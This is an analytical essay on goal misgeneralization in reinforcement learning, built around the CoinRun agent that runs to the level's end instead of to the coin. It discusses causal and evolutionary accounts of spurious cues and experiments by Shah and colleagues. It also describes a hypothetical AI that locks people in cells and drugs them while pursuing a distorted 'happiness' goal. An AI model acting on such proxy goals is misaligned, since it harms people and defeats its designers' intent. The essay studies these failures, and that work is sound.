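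If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, they suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help. Trinh and colleagues tested this approach, running each method on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Agents that asked when their action probabilities were uncertain got more coins than agents that never asked. Asking at random moments worked even better for the same amount of help, probably because more of the help came before the agent had passed the coin. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged the scene as unusual did about as well as asking at random.

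The expert was another agent that had trained on levels with the coin moved and received reward for collecting it there. Its help therefore supplied the information missing from the first agent's training. A human supervisor could also supply this, but would have to know what the agent should do in the new level.

### Every feature fails somewhere

The objection that every correlation fails somewhere applies to the coin's appearance as well as the end of the level. If a new version of CoinRun drew the coin as a blue square, an agent that learned to go to yellow discs would fail, and the yellow disc would be a spurious cue relative to the new levels.

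A natural way to decide which cues are spurious is to specify the deployment distribution, meaning the levels the agent will face later. If the coin is elsewhere in those levels but looks the same, the end of the level is a spurious cue and the yellow disc is not. Bell and Wang note that specifying the distribution takes some care, because a classifier may rely on a correlation that holds in photographs from another city but not in photographs from another continent.

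Sometimes there is a definite answer to where people will use a program. Bell and Wang discuss a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because the token's position differed slightly between hospitals. The token remains informative while the same hospitals keep the same habits and mix of patients. It may not be informative at a new hospital, but a buyer can find out which case applies.

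CoinRun has no such buyer, and nobody needs the coins. Langosco and colleagues chose to move the coin in the later levels, but they could have recoloured it instead. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that people with different interests, including developers and users, should define such tests together. That would make the choice of tests for a medical system less arbitrary, but people would still be making it.

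Specifying the deployment levels also doesn't settle how much failure is too much. If only one deployment level in 1,000 has the coin away from the end, few people would bother to retrain an agent that runs to the end. The loss in deployment can be anywhere from none to total, so "works in training and fails in deployment" is not a sharp distinction.

### Spurious only afterwards

Another objection is that this view makes an agent's reliance on a spurious cue depend on what happens later. Suppose an agent plays the original levels for a year and always succeeds, and then someone moves the coin. On this view, the agent now relies on a spurious cue, although its network is the same as the day before. The view also implies that if someone had deleted the agent before the coin was moved, it would never have relied on one.

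A cue can become spurious when the levels change, even if the agent doesn't, just as a road map goes out of date when someone builds a new road. But people who say that the CoinRun agent learned a spurious cue usually mean that something went wrong in training, which is more like a map that was wrong when it was printed. The deployment standard supports only the weaker criticism, that what the agent learned doesn't fit the later levels. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically look into spurious correlations only after a test has exposed a failure, which makes the two criticisms easy to confuse.

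A defender could appeal to expected levels instead of actual ones. Bell and Wang cite a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues for the view that spurious correlations are the ones that held in past data but that we would not count on to continue. This would let us decide whether a feature is spurious before deployment, but the answer would depend on whose expectations count. The original designers gave no sign of expecting the coin to move, whereas Langosco and colleagues knew it would because they planned to move it.

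### What a moved coin pays

The most serious objection is that a distribution of levels does not include a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the levels separately from the reward function so that they can consider several goals for the same levels. Their deployment distribution specifies how often each layout occurs. In the five-cell game, it might put the coin in cell 1 in every level, but it does not specify whether the agent is rewarded for going there. In those same levels, always moving right fails if the reward is for reaching the coin, and going to the coin fails if the reward is for reaching cell 5.

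An agent also can't find out which feature is part of the task by exploring the new levels without reward. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent, which used a proprietary algorithm, explore 50 levels with the coin moved and no reward. By comparing what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training, the algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then had to choose between them by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued the average of both candidates, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%.

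Zuo and Wang prove a similar limit for forecasting. With their method, a forecaster decides whether to use X by examining the observed variables in a new setting, without the outcomes. This often works, because a disturbance to X tends to change its variance or its correlation with C₂. But extra noise of variance 4 produces the same distribution of X and C₂ whether it enters the hidden cause C₁ or the measurement X, so the forecaster cannot distinguish the two cases from any amount of data on X and C₂ alone. Using X reduces the error from 6 to 2.5 if the noise is in the hidden cause, but increases it from 2 to 2.5 if the noise is in the measurement.

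A defender of the deployment standard can reply that deployment should include the reward as well as the levels, as Irpan and Song's definition of a task already does. In some fields this is unproblematic, because the right answers in the new setting do not depend on anyone's choice. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimization programs would do better on a given problem, which anyone can check by running both programs. The programs only compare candidate solutions by score, so stretching the scores unevenly while keeping their order does not affect what the programs do, but it changes many of the measurements that the model used. On the stretched problems, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 85% to 23%, whereas a model restricted to unaffected measurements explained 45% on both the original and the stretched problems.

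The reward in a game is different because someone has to choose it. A tester who moves the coin can keep the old reward rule or write a new one that rewards reaching the end, and neither choice would misreport anything. If the tester keeps the old rule because the program already works that way, the verdict on the agent depends on the reward program. If the tester chooses a rule to suit what people want from the agent, the verdict depends on intent. Running to the end counted as a failure because Langosco and colleagues both moved the coins and kept the rule that rewards touching them.

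## Judging by what causes the reward

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin but did not change the reward function. One possible standard is therefore whether a feature triggers the reward under that function, regardless of what the designers wanted or which levels the agent meets later. On this view, the coin is part of the task because touching it triggers the reward, while the end of the level is not, because standing there triggers nothing. This was already true during training, so the standard applies before anyone moves the coin.

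On this view, an intervention changes only one variable, so a tester who intervenes on the coin's position moves the coin and keeps the reward rule fixed. This answers the objection that the tester could equally well write a new rule. Changing the rule too would create a different mechanism, and the result would be no evidence about what caused the reward in the original one.

### The graph and the two interventions

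A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. A simple graph of CoinRun has five variables. The agent's actions affect the character's position. The character's position and the coin's position determine whether the two touch, and contact determines the reward. No arrow runs directly from the character's position to the reward.

Cobbe and colleagues support this graph when they state that "the only reward in the environment is obtained by collecting the coin". The documentation in OpenAI's public code repository, *Procgen Benchmark*, is less clear. It describes one option, which applies to all 16 games, with the sentence "When you reach the end of a level, the episode is ended". This probably just means finishing a level, since several of the games have no far end to reach, but read literally it describes games in which reaching a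 certain position ends play. Changing the game and watching what happens is a better test than reading descriptions of it.

The test requires one change that lets the character touch the coin somewhere other than the end, and another that lets it reach the end without touching the coin. The table shows the reward under each of four possible rules.

| The program pays for | Touching the coin at the end | Touching the coin elsewhere | Reaching the end without the coin |
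|---|---|---|---|
| the coin | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| the end | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| the coin, but only at the end | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The original levels produce only the first column of rewards, where all four rules agree. Neither change alone is enough to tell the rules apart. For example, if touching a coin elsewhere brings reward, the program may give reward only for the coin or for either one.

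Researchers have in effect made both changes. In the tests with moved coins, agents earned reward when they ran into a coin on their way right. In *coinrun videos*, the recordings from Shah and colleagues' replication, agents earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin. Only the top row fits both results.

If the task is whatever triggers the reward, a reward function can never reward the wrong thing. By this standard, the boat that went round in circles collecting points did its task perfectly, and the designer who put a coin at the far end of the level only to check that her agent had crossed it set a coin-collecting task. Calling the boat's behaviour a failure requires another standard, most likely the designer's intent.

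### What the training levels cannot test

The graph makes a prediction about data. Once we know whether the character touched the coin, its position should tell us nothing more about the reward:

P(reward | contact, at the end) = P(reward | contact, elsewhere).

Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Suppose a recording of the original game contains 1,000 moments, of which 10 have the character touching the coin at the end and 990 have neither. The left side is 10 out of 10, or 1. The right side is 0 out of 0, because the character never touched a coin anywhere else. The rival graph, in which position triggers the reward and contact is idle, predicts that

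P(reward | at the end, contact) = P(reward | at the end, no contact),

and here too the right side is 0 out of 0. The recording contradicts neither graph, and a recording a thousand times as long would have the same gaps.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) say in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* that the training set has to contain examples in which the correlation fails. To study how many such examples are needed, they used artificial data with a causal graph they had chosen. Two yes-or-no variables, A and B, determined where a point lay on a plane, and A also influenced B. A network had to predict both values from the point's location. Because A and B usually went together, the network could guess A from the features that reflected B. They then added points for which they had set B independently of A.

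In the easiest version, where the four combinations of A and B formed well-separated clusters, a network could learn the right boundary with B set by hand in only 1% of the points, as long as each training batch contained only one kind of data. When batches mixed the two kinds, networks began to go wrong only when the share fell to about 1%. A more complicated boundary required a larger share, and larger networks did better on it. When the clusters overlapped, so that no rule could get every point right, larger networks did worse, especially if few of the points had B set by hand. The 2% that greatly improved the CoinRun agents is therefore close to the share needed in the easiest version, but the amount depends on the problem and the network. All these data sets contained some exceptions, while the original CoinRun levels had none.

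Sometimes nobody has set a variable by hand, but the data come from several sources that differ. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* in 2019 to use those differences. The method treats each source as a separate environment and looks for features on which the same prediction rule is the best possible in every environment.

Suppose one generator makes levels where reaching the end brings reward 90% of the time, and another makes levels where it does so 60% of the time. Touching the coin always brings reward in both. The best forecast from position differs between the generators, while the best forecast from contact stays the same, so the method keeps contact. If both generators always put the coin at the end, both forecasts are 100% in both environments, and the method can't choose between them. More generators with different monsters and backgrounds wouldn't help.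 For the method to work, someone has to supply environments that differ in how often the coin is at the end.

An agent can find out by experiment which of two variables causes the reward only if its actions can separate them. In the five-cell game with the coin in cell 5, the agent's moves are interventions on the character's position, but no sequence of moves puts it in cell 5 without the coin, or on the coin in another cell. To test whether the coin or the cell causes the reward, the agent would have to be able to move the coin, for instance by picking it up and carrying it.

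Even when an agent's actions separate the variables, the agent may not learn from the result. In Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests, the agent received nothing for picking up a key, so its training contained plenty of evidence that keys alone bring no reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, which made it sensible to take every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the delay lowered its discounted reward. Ordinary training only makes rewarded actions more likely, and does not require the agent to work out what causes the reward.

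### Two programs with the same levels

Suppose that programmers build the games in the table's top two rows. The *coin program* gives reward for touching the coin, and its level generator always puts the coin at the end. The *end program* gives reward for reaching the end and draws a coin there as decoration. The end program is plausible. *Procgen Benchmark* includes CaveFlyer, in which most of the reward comes from flying a ship to the exit of a network of caves, and a programmer could draw that exit as a coin.

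Every training episode is the same in both programs, including every pixel and the moment play stops. As with the two reward functions in the five-cell game, training from the same random seed produces identical networks. On the causal view, the tasks still differ. An agent that runs to the end has learned what the end program rewards but not what the coin program rewards.

This resembles the case of the two designers who ran the same training with different wishes, except that here the difference is in the machine the agent played on, not in what the designers wanted. Anyone with access to the code can check this difference without asking what somebody meant, so the causal standard is more objective than intent.

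It is harder to say that the tasks differ *for the agent*. Suppose one worker is paid $20 an hour to pack boxes and another is paid $2 a box. If both always pack ten boxes an hour, they earn the same amount. Their contracts still differ, which will matter when a machine breaks down, and the workers can learn this by reading them. The agent had no way to learn which program was running, because nothing it observed, did or received in training depended on it. The tasks differ for a programmer who can read and change the code, but the difference has no consequences for the agent until it meets a level where the coin is not at the end.

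The difference between the programs may also disappear when the code is compiled. A compiler turns written code into instructions for a processor, and it may replace any check with a quicker one that always gives the same result. If a programmer writes the coin version of the five-cell game with the coin fixed in cell 5, the compiler could replace "is the agent where the coin is?" with "is the agent in cell 5?". The processor would then run the end program. Changing the coin's position in the written code and compiling it again would move the reward with the coin, but redrawing the coin elsewhere while the compiled game is running would leave the reward in cell 5. Whether the coin causes the reward therefore depends on which of these changes counts as the intervention.

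In the CoinRun experiments this worry is only theoretical, because researchers changed the generator and the reward moved with the coin. But it shows that a claim about what causes the reward is partly a claim about what would happen if someone changed the game, and there can be more than one way to change it.

### Moving right is a cause too

In the original levels, running right also causes the reward because it brings the character into contact with the coin, so it is not spurious in the statistical sense.

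In the original levels, contact never varies separately from arrival, so a learner can leave contact out and learn only that running right leads to reward. This shorter causal account is wrong about the mechanism, but it predicts reward in every training level as well as the longer account does, so nothing in training contradicts it.

It may also be closer to what the agent learned. In an early account of the experiment, Koch, Langosco and colleagues classed "move right" as a proxy in the agent's *action space*, the set of moves available to it. They contrasted it with a proxy that is a simple feature of the image, such as a yellow coin. An agent that learned to move right has learned an action that causes reward in every level it has played, rather than confusing one visible thing with another.

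The usual reply distinguishes *direct* causes from *upstream* ones. A variable is a direct cause of the reward if changing it changes the reward while we hold the other variables on the list fixed. Moving the character right while preventing contact produces no reward, but dropping the coin on a stationary character does. So contact is the direct cause, and running right is an upstream cause that works only through contact.

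One reason to treat the coin as the goal and running right as a means is that touching the coin causes the reward. Touching it brings reward in every level the program can run, whereas running right does so only when the coin is in the way. This holds for any change to the levels that leaves the reward function the same, so the argument doesn't require specifying a deployment distribution.

However, which cause is direct depends on which variables we include. Suppose we add the variable "the program adds 10 to the score". If we hold that fixed, contact no longer affects the reward, so contact has become an upstream cause. By the same reasoning as before, the task would now be to get 10 added to the score by any route. We stop at contact because a person describing the game would stop there, and that reason is not in the causal graph.

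The coin's appearance raises a similar problem. *Procgen Benchmark* has an option that replaces the drawn objects in its games with plain rectangles of a single colour. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and touching it still gave the reward. So the character gets the reward by touching the object that the program treats as the coin, whether or not it looks like a yellow disc. But an agent that receives just pixels can observe that object only through its picture.

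By a strict causal standard, the yellow disc is much like the end of the level, since it always accompanied the reward but did not trigger it. It is fair to reply that the disc is a sign of the coin and not a rival to it, but the end of the level was also a reliable sign of where the coin was. The difference is that researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level but still showed it as a yellow disc.

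The standard helps even less with the agents that had learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If contact with the object triggered the reward in that case too, then neither its colour nor its shape caused the reward, so the causal graph gives no reason to prefer either choice.

### Selection of and selection for

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar problem about evolution. Two traits often occur together in a species, and it is not obvious what makes one of them the trait that natural selection favoured. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a distinction and illustrated it with his young son's toy, in a passage reprinted in *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom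 one. When the child shakes it, each ball falls until the holes are too small for it, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom.

*From Toys to Games* mentions that the balls also differ in colour. Suppose all the smallest balls are green. Shaking the toy then brings the green balls to the bottom, but it does so because they are small. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small ones.

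In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. There is selection of a trait if individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it. There is selection for a trait if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population. If two traits always occur together, there is selection of both or of neither, but there may be selection for only one.

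In the original CoinRun levels, the rewarded moments come at the end of the level, but they are rewarded because the agent touches the coin. The two interventions are like adding two balls to the toy: a large green one, which stays near the top, and a small red one, which reaches the bottom.

### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, denied that evolution provides any facts about which traits were selected for. His example is a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the small black dots in its surroundings are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies and leave the same number of offspring, so natural selection favours both equally. To say that it selected for catching flies, one has to say what would have happened if many of the dots had not been flies, and Fodor asked what could make such a claim true.

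Fodor could think of two things that might determine which of two linked traits is selected for. The first is a mind. His imaginary Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. She selects for price rather than roots because price is what she has in mind, but evolution has no mind. The second is a general law about which traits succeed. Fodor doubted that there are any such laws, because being large or green helps some creatures in some places and harms others elsewhere. A scientist in a laboratory could vary one trait and hold the others fixed, but natural selection, he wrote, "has no access to the method of differences".

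Fodor remarks in a note that what selection selects for is a lot like what reinforcement reinforces, and that neither can be inferred directly from its effects. His argument also applies to CoinRun. The training algorithm receives rewards from levels where the coin is always at the end, and it cannot move the coin to test whether the coin or the end causes the reward.

Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, replied that scientists can tell apart traits that always occur together, which evolution cannot do. If a fox's speed always goes with a smooth tail, a biologist who wants to know which of them helps the fox has to separate them experimentally. Evolution does not distinguish between them until one becomes a disadvantage. Harnad makes the same point about an animal that a trainer rewards for choosing a green triangle. Further tests can show whether it was choosing by colour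 or by shape, which Harnad calls "perfectly normal science".

However, Harnad's two examples involve different questions. The biologist studying the fox wants to know which trait brings the advantage, while the tester wants to know which feature the trained animal uses. Moving the coin in CoinRun answered both questions by showing that the reward depended on touching the coin but the agent relied on direction.

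Sober replies that ordinary causal facts make claims about "selection for" true. Biologists have good evidence, for instance, that agricultural pests evolved under selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT, and he thinks any argument implying that no such claim is ever true is refuted by that implication. He also thinks Fodor looked for laws in the wrong form, because a law about fitness has to mention the environment. One such law comes from a model by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If a population mates at random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there is selection for producing equal numbers of each and against producing more daughters.

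Fodor had meanwhile conceded that the toy sorts by shape and not by colour (his version has round red marbles and square ones of other colours). He explained this by the toy's structure, since its holes let only round things through. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature could not make the same kind of distinction. Fodor's draft partly answers this by saying that the toy involves no competition. It would sort a single marble in the same way, whereas natural selection always compares rivals.

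### Two kinds of sorting in CoinRun

Training in CoinRun contains both a mechanism like the toy and a process like natural selection. The reward function resembles the toy because it rewards a single agent for touching the coin, without comparing it to other agents, and because anyone can inspect its structure. It also meets Fodor's demand for a law, since the rule covers every level the program can run, including levels the generator never produces. His objection has little force here because the program would reward touching the coin even if no mind had ever wanted coins.

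The training algorithm, by contrast, is more like natural selection, because it makes behaviours more or less likely according to the reward that followed them. Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives actually present, and early in training the alternatives to running right are mostly standing still and wandering. Running right causes more reward than these do. Heading for the coin would also have caused more reward than these, but it has no advantage over running right on any of the original levels. Training therefore selected for running right over standing still or wandering, but did not select between running right and seeking the coin. Fodor's objection stands on this point, because the algorithm could not separate the two.

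So the causal standard gives different answers for the reward and the agent. The reward was for touching the coin. But an agent that ran right did well because it ran right, so by Sober's definition training selected for running right. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which favoured whatever left more descendants and produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Eating is an upstream cause of having children, much as running right was of touching the coin.

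Some philosophers try to derive what a mental state represents from what evolution selected the underlying mechanism for. On their theories, a frog's state is about flies if catching flies helped its ancestors. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the main objection, that selection leaves the content indeterminate. The most common reply relies on Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of, and Artiga notes that a well-known paper by Goode and Griffiths attacked that reply.

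CoinRun gives some reason to side with the critics. We know more about its reward function than biologists will ever know about a frog's ancestry, and it rewarded only contact with coins. Yet when Trinh and colleagues examined the trained agent's internal state, they found hardly any sign that the agent registered the coin.

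## Whether the agent that runs to the end has made an error

The CoinRun program rewarded the agent for touching the coin, and the agent learned to run right. Whether the agent made a mistake depends partly on what "the reward it was given" means. The phrase can refer to the numbers the training algorithm used, one for each moment of play, or to the program that produced them.

### The numbers and the program

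Running right had no regret in the five-cell game while the coin stayed in cell 5, so by that measure it was not an error. A real CoinRun agent does sometimes die in a pit, which is an error by anyone's standard, but an agent heading for the coin could have died in the same pit.

Measured by the program, the same policy can do as badly as possible, earning none of the available reward when the coin is in cell 1. In CoinRun the loss is smaller, because an agent running right hits some coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues' agent missed about 41% of randomly placed coins. With a reward of 10 per coin, its regret was about 4.1 per level, ignoring discounting.

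The usual definition of goal misgeneralization relies on the program. According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new levels while still acting in a goal-directed way. To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of a run τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · P(R),  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · P(d).

The left-hand formula gives the probability of the run if the policy is an *agent* pursuing some reward function R, averaged over all candidates for R. The right-hand formula gives the run's probability if the policy is a *device*, a fixed rule d that maps situations to moves with no goal. The policy counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes its runs more probable, on average, than the device explanation does.

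They tried this in a small grid where the goal was always a single square. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent, both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that kept going to the square where the goal had been during training. It gave 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. So the test for goal-directedness separates competent policies from broken ones, but it can't show whether a competent policy has the right goal. Only the condition about low reward can show that, and the new levels have no reward unless someone runs the old program on them.

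One of the researchers behind this definition later questioned that step, writing in a comment on the forum post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". The researcher added that an agent's goal might concern things outside the game, which the reward function does not cover at all, but knew of no definition with smaller flaws.

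The doubt is not very serious for CoinRun, because anyone can run the program on a level with the coin moved and see the result. It is more serious for other kinds of training. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a language model trained to predict the next word of texts people have written. Where nobody has written a text, there is no next word to compare the prediction with, so the model has no score.

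Even in CoinRun, the training algorithm had only the numbers to work with, so the agent's error relative to the program is like the error in a weather forecast. We can measure how far off the forecast was, but the forecaster may still have made the best possible use of the evidence. Statisticians routinely use the term "prediction error" in this way, without suggesting that anyone was at fault.

### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

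The word "misgeneralization" seems to imply more than that a system failed to do what was intended. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the word with an example of two AI systems that tell jokes and buy flowers in training, and both seem to have learned to make people happy. One has a concept of happiness that matches ours only in familiar cases, and when it becomes more capable, it locks people in separate cells and drugs them with opiates. The other never aimed at happiness, but had several unrelated desires, such as for energy and memory, which together happened to produce kind behaviour until its circumstances changed.

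The post considers the word misleading for both systems, but especially for the one that never aimed at happiness. It compares that system to primates that become clever enough to invent condoms. The primates have not wrongly extended a concept of genetic fitness, because no such concept was guiding them.

The CoinRun agent seems more like the primates. If it has no notion of the coin, as Trinh and colleagues' results suggest, it cannot have applied that notion wrongly when it kept running right in the new levels.

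Steven Byrnes defended the word "misgeneralization" in the discussion. He used "generalization" to mean whatever an agent does in situations outside its training, even if the agent performs no mental act of extrapolating. He said the "mis" reflects the programmer's point of view. He first explained it as behaviour that makes the programmer unhappy, and later changed this to behaviour that is wrong given what the software was supposed to do.

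Byrnes made the change after a reply from a participant called Joe, who thought the word suggested "some natural correct generalization". Joe preferred "malgeneralization", for an outcome that somebody dislikes but that is not incorrect. Byrnes answered that programmers often run their code, see it do something unexpected, and say that it did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they had planned. Joe accepted that one could use "misgeneralize" like "misbehave", but still expected it to confuse people. Neither was sure about "malgeneralization", which Joe worried might sound like an abbreviation of "malicious generalization".

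Byrnes and Joe hardly disagree about the facts, since Byrnes does not claim that the training levels contain a correct answer and Joe does not deny that programmers can be disappointed. They disagree about whether readers will take the word to mean more than Byrnes does, and the same discussion contains some evidence that they will. One participant suggested that a model with unlimited data and training time should converge on an ideal version of its objective, and that misgeneralization happens when training stops too early. But in CoinRun, longer training on the original levels would not have helped.

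Byrnes's use of the word also differs from the definition in Langosco and colleagues' paper. The designer who wanted an agent that crosses levels added the coin only as a check. When the coin moves, her agent runs past it competently and earns little reward, so it meets the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization. But nothing has gone wrong by Byrnes's standard, because the software did what she planned.

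Someone else in the discussion defended the term on different grounds. On this account, the goal that misgeneralizes is one that observers attribute to the agent to predict its behaviour. During training, "it is trying to get the coin" and "it is trying to get to the right" both predicted everything the agent did. After the coin moved, only the second description still worked. This account avoids speculation about what goes on inside the agent, but it also means that the first description failed and that, if anyone made a mistake, it was the observers who had relied on it.

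Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour. They call a goal *consistent* with a system's behaviour in some setting if the behaviour can be viewed as pursuing that goal well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. An agent that could not learn to reach coins in mid-level would therefore lack a capability rather than have a wrong goal.

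### Reward as a way of selecting behaviour

*Two notions of a goal* mentions the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training an agent with reward does not by itself make it try to get reward. People nonetheless often describe reinforcement learning as if the agent were offered a reward and tried to earn it. On that description, an agent that runs past the coin has failed at its job.

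The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, which restates part of Turner's argument, points out that the reward function scores the agent's play only afterwards and that the network never receives the score as an input. It compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. After enough generations the dogs will sit on command, although none ever got a biscuit.

The essay describes initial confusion about the CoinRun result, because it looked as though the agent wanted the coin during training and then wanted to go right in the test. If reward selects behaviour, no such change occurred. Training favoured networks that reached the coin, including those that always moved right, and it produced a network that always moved right.

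On this view, the agent was never told to get the coin, so it did not disobey an instruction by running to the end. Similarly, if a breeder always gave the command to sit in a loud voice, some of the dogs might learn to sit at any loud noise. This might annoy the breeder, but the dogs would not be disobeying a command.

One reply to *Models Don't "Get Reward"* is that the distinction makes no difference to CoinRun. Imagine a dog that hears a sum and gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the right number from 1 to 10. During training, the answer always happens to be 6. The dog learns to put its paw on 6, and nobody would say it had learned arithmetic. The dog gets biscuits and presumably wants them, yet its training is just as ambiguous as the agent's.

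How reward works matters for whether the learner made a mistake, although the reply is right that the ambiguity does not depend on it. When the answer is 4 and the dog puts its paw on 6, it misses a biscuit it wanted, so it has failed by its own standard as well as the trainer's. There is no sign that the CoinRun agent missed anything it wanted by running past the coin.

Another reply is that the comparison with biscuits is sound. The biscuit itself goes to the dog's stomach, but signals from the tongue and nose reach the brain and change it in ways that make sitting more likely, much as the training algorithm changes a network. If the dog gets a reward, then perhaps the network does too. Even on this view, the two differ because a dog remembers earlier biscuits and can expect another one, while the CoinRun agent starts each episode with no record of the last one except in its weights.

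A further reply warns against taking the word "selection" too literally, because training moves in small steps and cannot pick freely from all the networks that would score well. It may never reach an excellent network whose neighbours all score badly. Similarly, if two policies earn the same reward but a slightly clumsier version of one does terribly, training is less likely to arrive at that one. The essay's author agreed that "this network would score well" and "training is likely to produce this network" are separate claims. The point helps explain why training might produce a right-runner and not a coin-seeker, but it gives no reason to call either mistaken.

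Several participants objected that some learning systems do receive their reward. In the method used for CoinRun, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, learns by comparing its estimates with the rewards that follow. The essay's author replied that the actor, which chooses the moves, still receives only observations. Another participant pointed out that the actor and the critic often share part of one network, so what the critic learns about reward also shapes the actor. The author also mentioned Decision Transformers, a type of model that takes reward as an input.

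Turner's claim remains controversial for reinforcement learning in general. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. The narrower claim is enough for the CoinRun actor, which chose its moves from images alone. In the levels where the coin had been moved, nothing in those images showed that the actor was earning no reward.

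Agents trained on enough CoinRun levels do well on new levels from the same generator, so they are not overfitting in the usual sense, though one comment dismisses the whole result as "just over-fitting". Overfitting of that kind would be a straightforward reason to fault the agent.

### What the agent had to go on

How fair it is to call the agent's behavior a mistake seems to depend on what information it had. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in cases of goal misgeneralization as correct but "underspecified", meaning that several goals fit it. Their experiments differ in how much information the agent had to tell those goals apart. The original CoinRun experiment is at one extreme, because the coin was at the end of every training level and the agent received no reward signal in the test.

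In Monster Gridworld, training did contain some of the relevant information. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

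Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters almost always remain during the first 25 steps, so this agent had little practice acting without them. In the long episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, and this agent then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

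Unlike the CoinRun agent, the shield collector had evidence against its proxy goal. It had received reward for eating apples but never for picking up a shield. Its behaviour reflected some of this evidence, since it fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

The habit may even have been a small error judged by the numbers in training. Suppose the monsters disappear early in one short episode out of 50, and that collecting shields after that loses the agent one apple. The average loss is 0.02 apples per episode, which training could easily fail to correct. Someone who knew that shields are useful only against monsters would see at once that collecting them afterwards was pointless, but the training algorithm does not use knowledge of what a shield is for.

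The agents in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld had stopped learning before they were tested. *Two notions of a goal* points out that such an agent can only choose actions, whereas people keep learning from feedback as they act. In Tree Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent never stops learning either. It earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, on a grid that holds at most ten. New trees grow faster when more are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none.

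At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement brought more reward. That early experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop at a rate the trees can sustain". The agent became good at chopping, cut down all the trees in most copies of the game, and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer were standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back, so the agent could not recover.

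It seems harsh to call the first deforestation a misuse of evidence, because nothing the agent had experienced warned against it. The criticism would be fairer if the agent had gone on behaving the same way after a long period without reward, because its evidence would then have been different.

The agent with the misleading partner could observe during the test that something was wrong. This agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, it sometimes had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared. Following the partner earned no reward in itself.

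Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties, doing far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its inputs included its past reward as well as what it saw. Shah and colleagues would have liked the agent to follow the partner at first, then explore by itself once it detected the penalty. They comment that the agent could, in principle, easily detect that it was visiting the wrong places.

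Here "error" begins to fit in something like its everyday sense, because the agent kept following its partner while its own input showed that this was failing. In its defence, a partner in training always knew the way, so the agent never had to learn that a penalty might be a reason to stop following one. The reward input is a number like any other to the network, and it will make the agent stop only if training has connected it with stopping. Still, this defence is weaker than the CoinRun agent's, which had no such signal to learn from.

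In a fourth experiment by Shah and colleagues, the mistake is even harder to excuse, because the learner was given the rule in words. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a short text describing a computer system that evaluates arithmetic expressions by asking for the values of any unknown variables and then giving the answer. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknown variables. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

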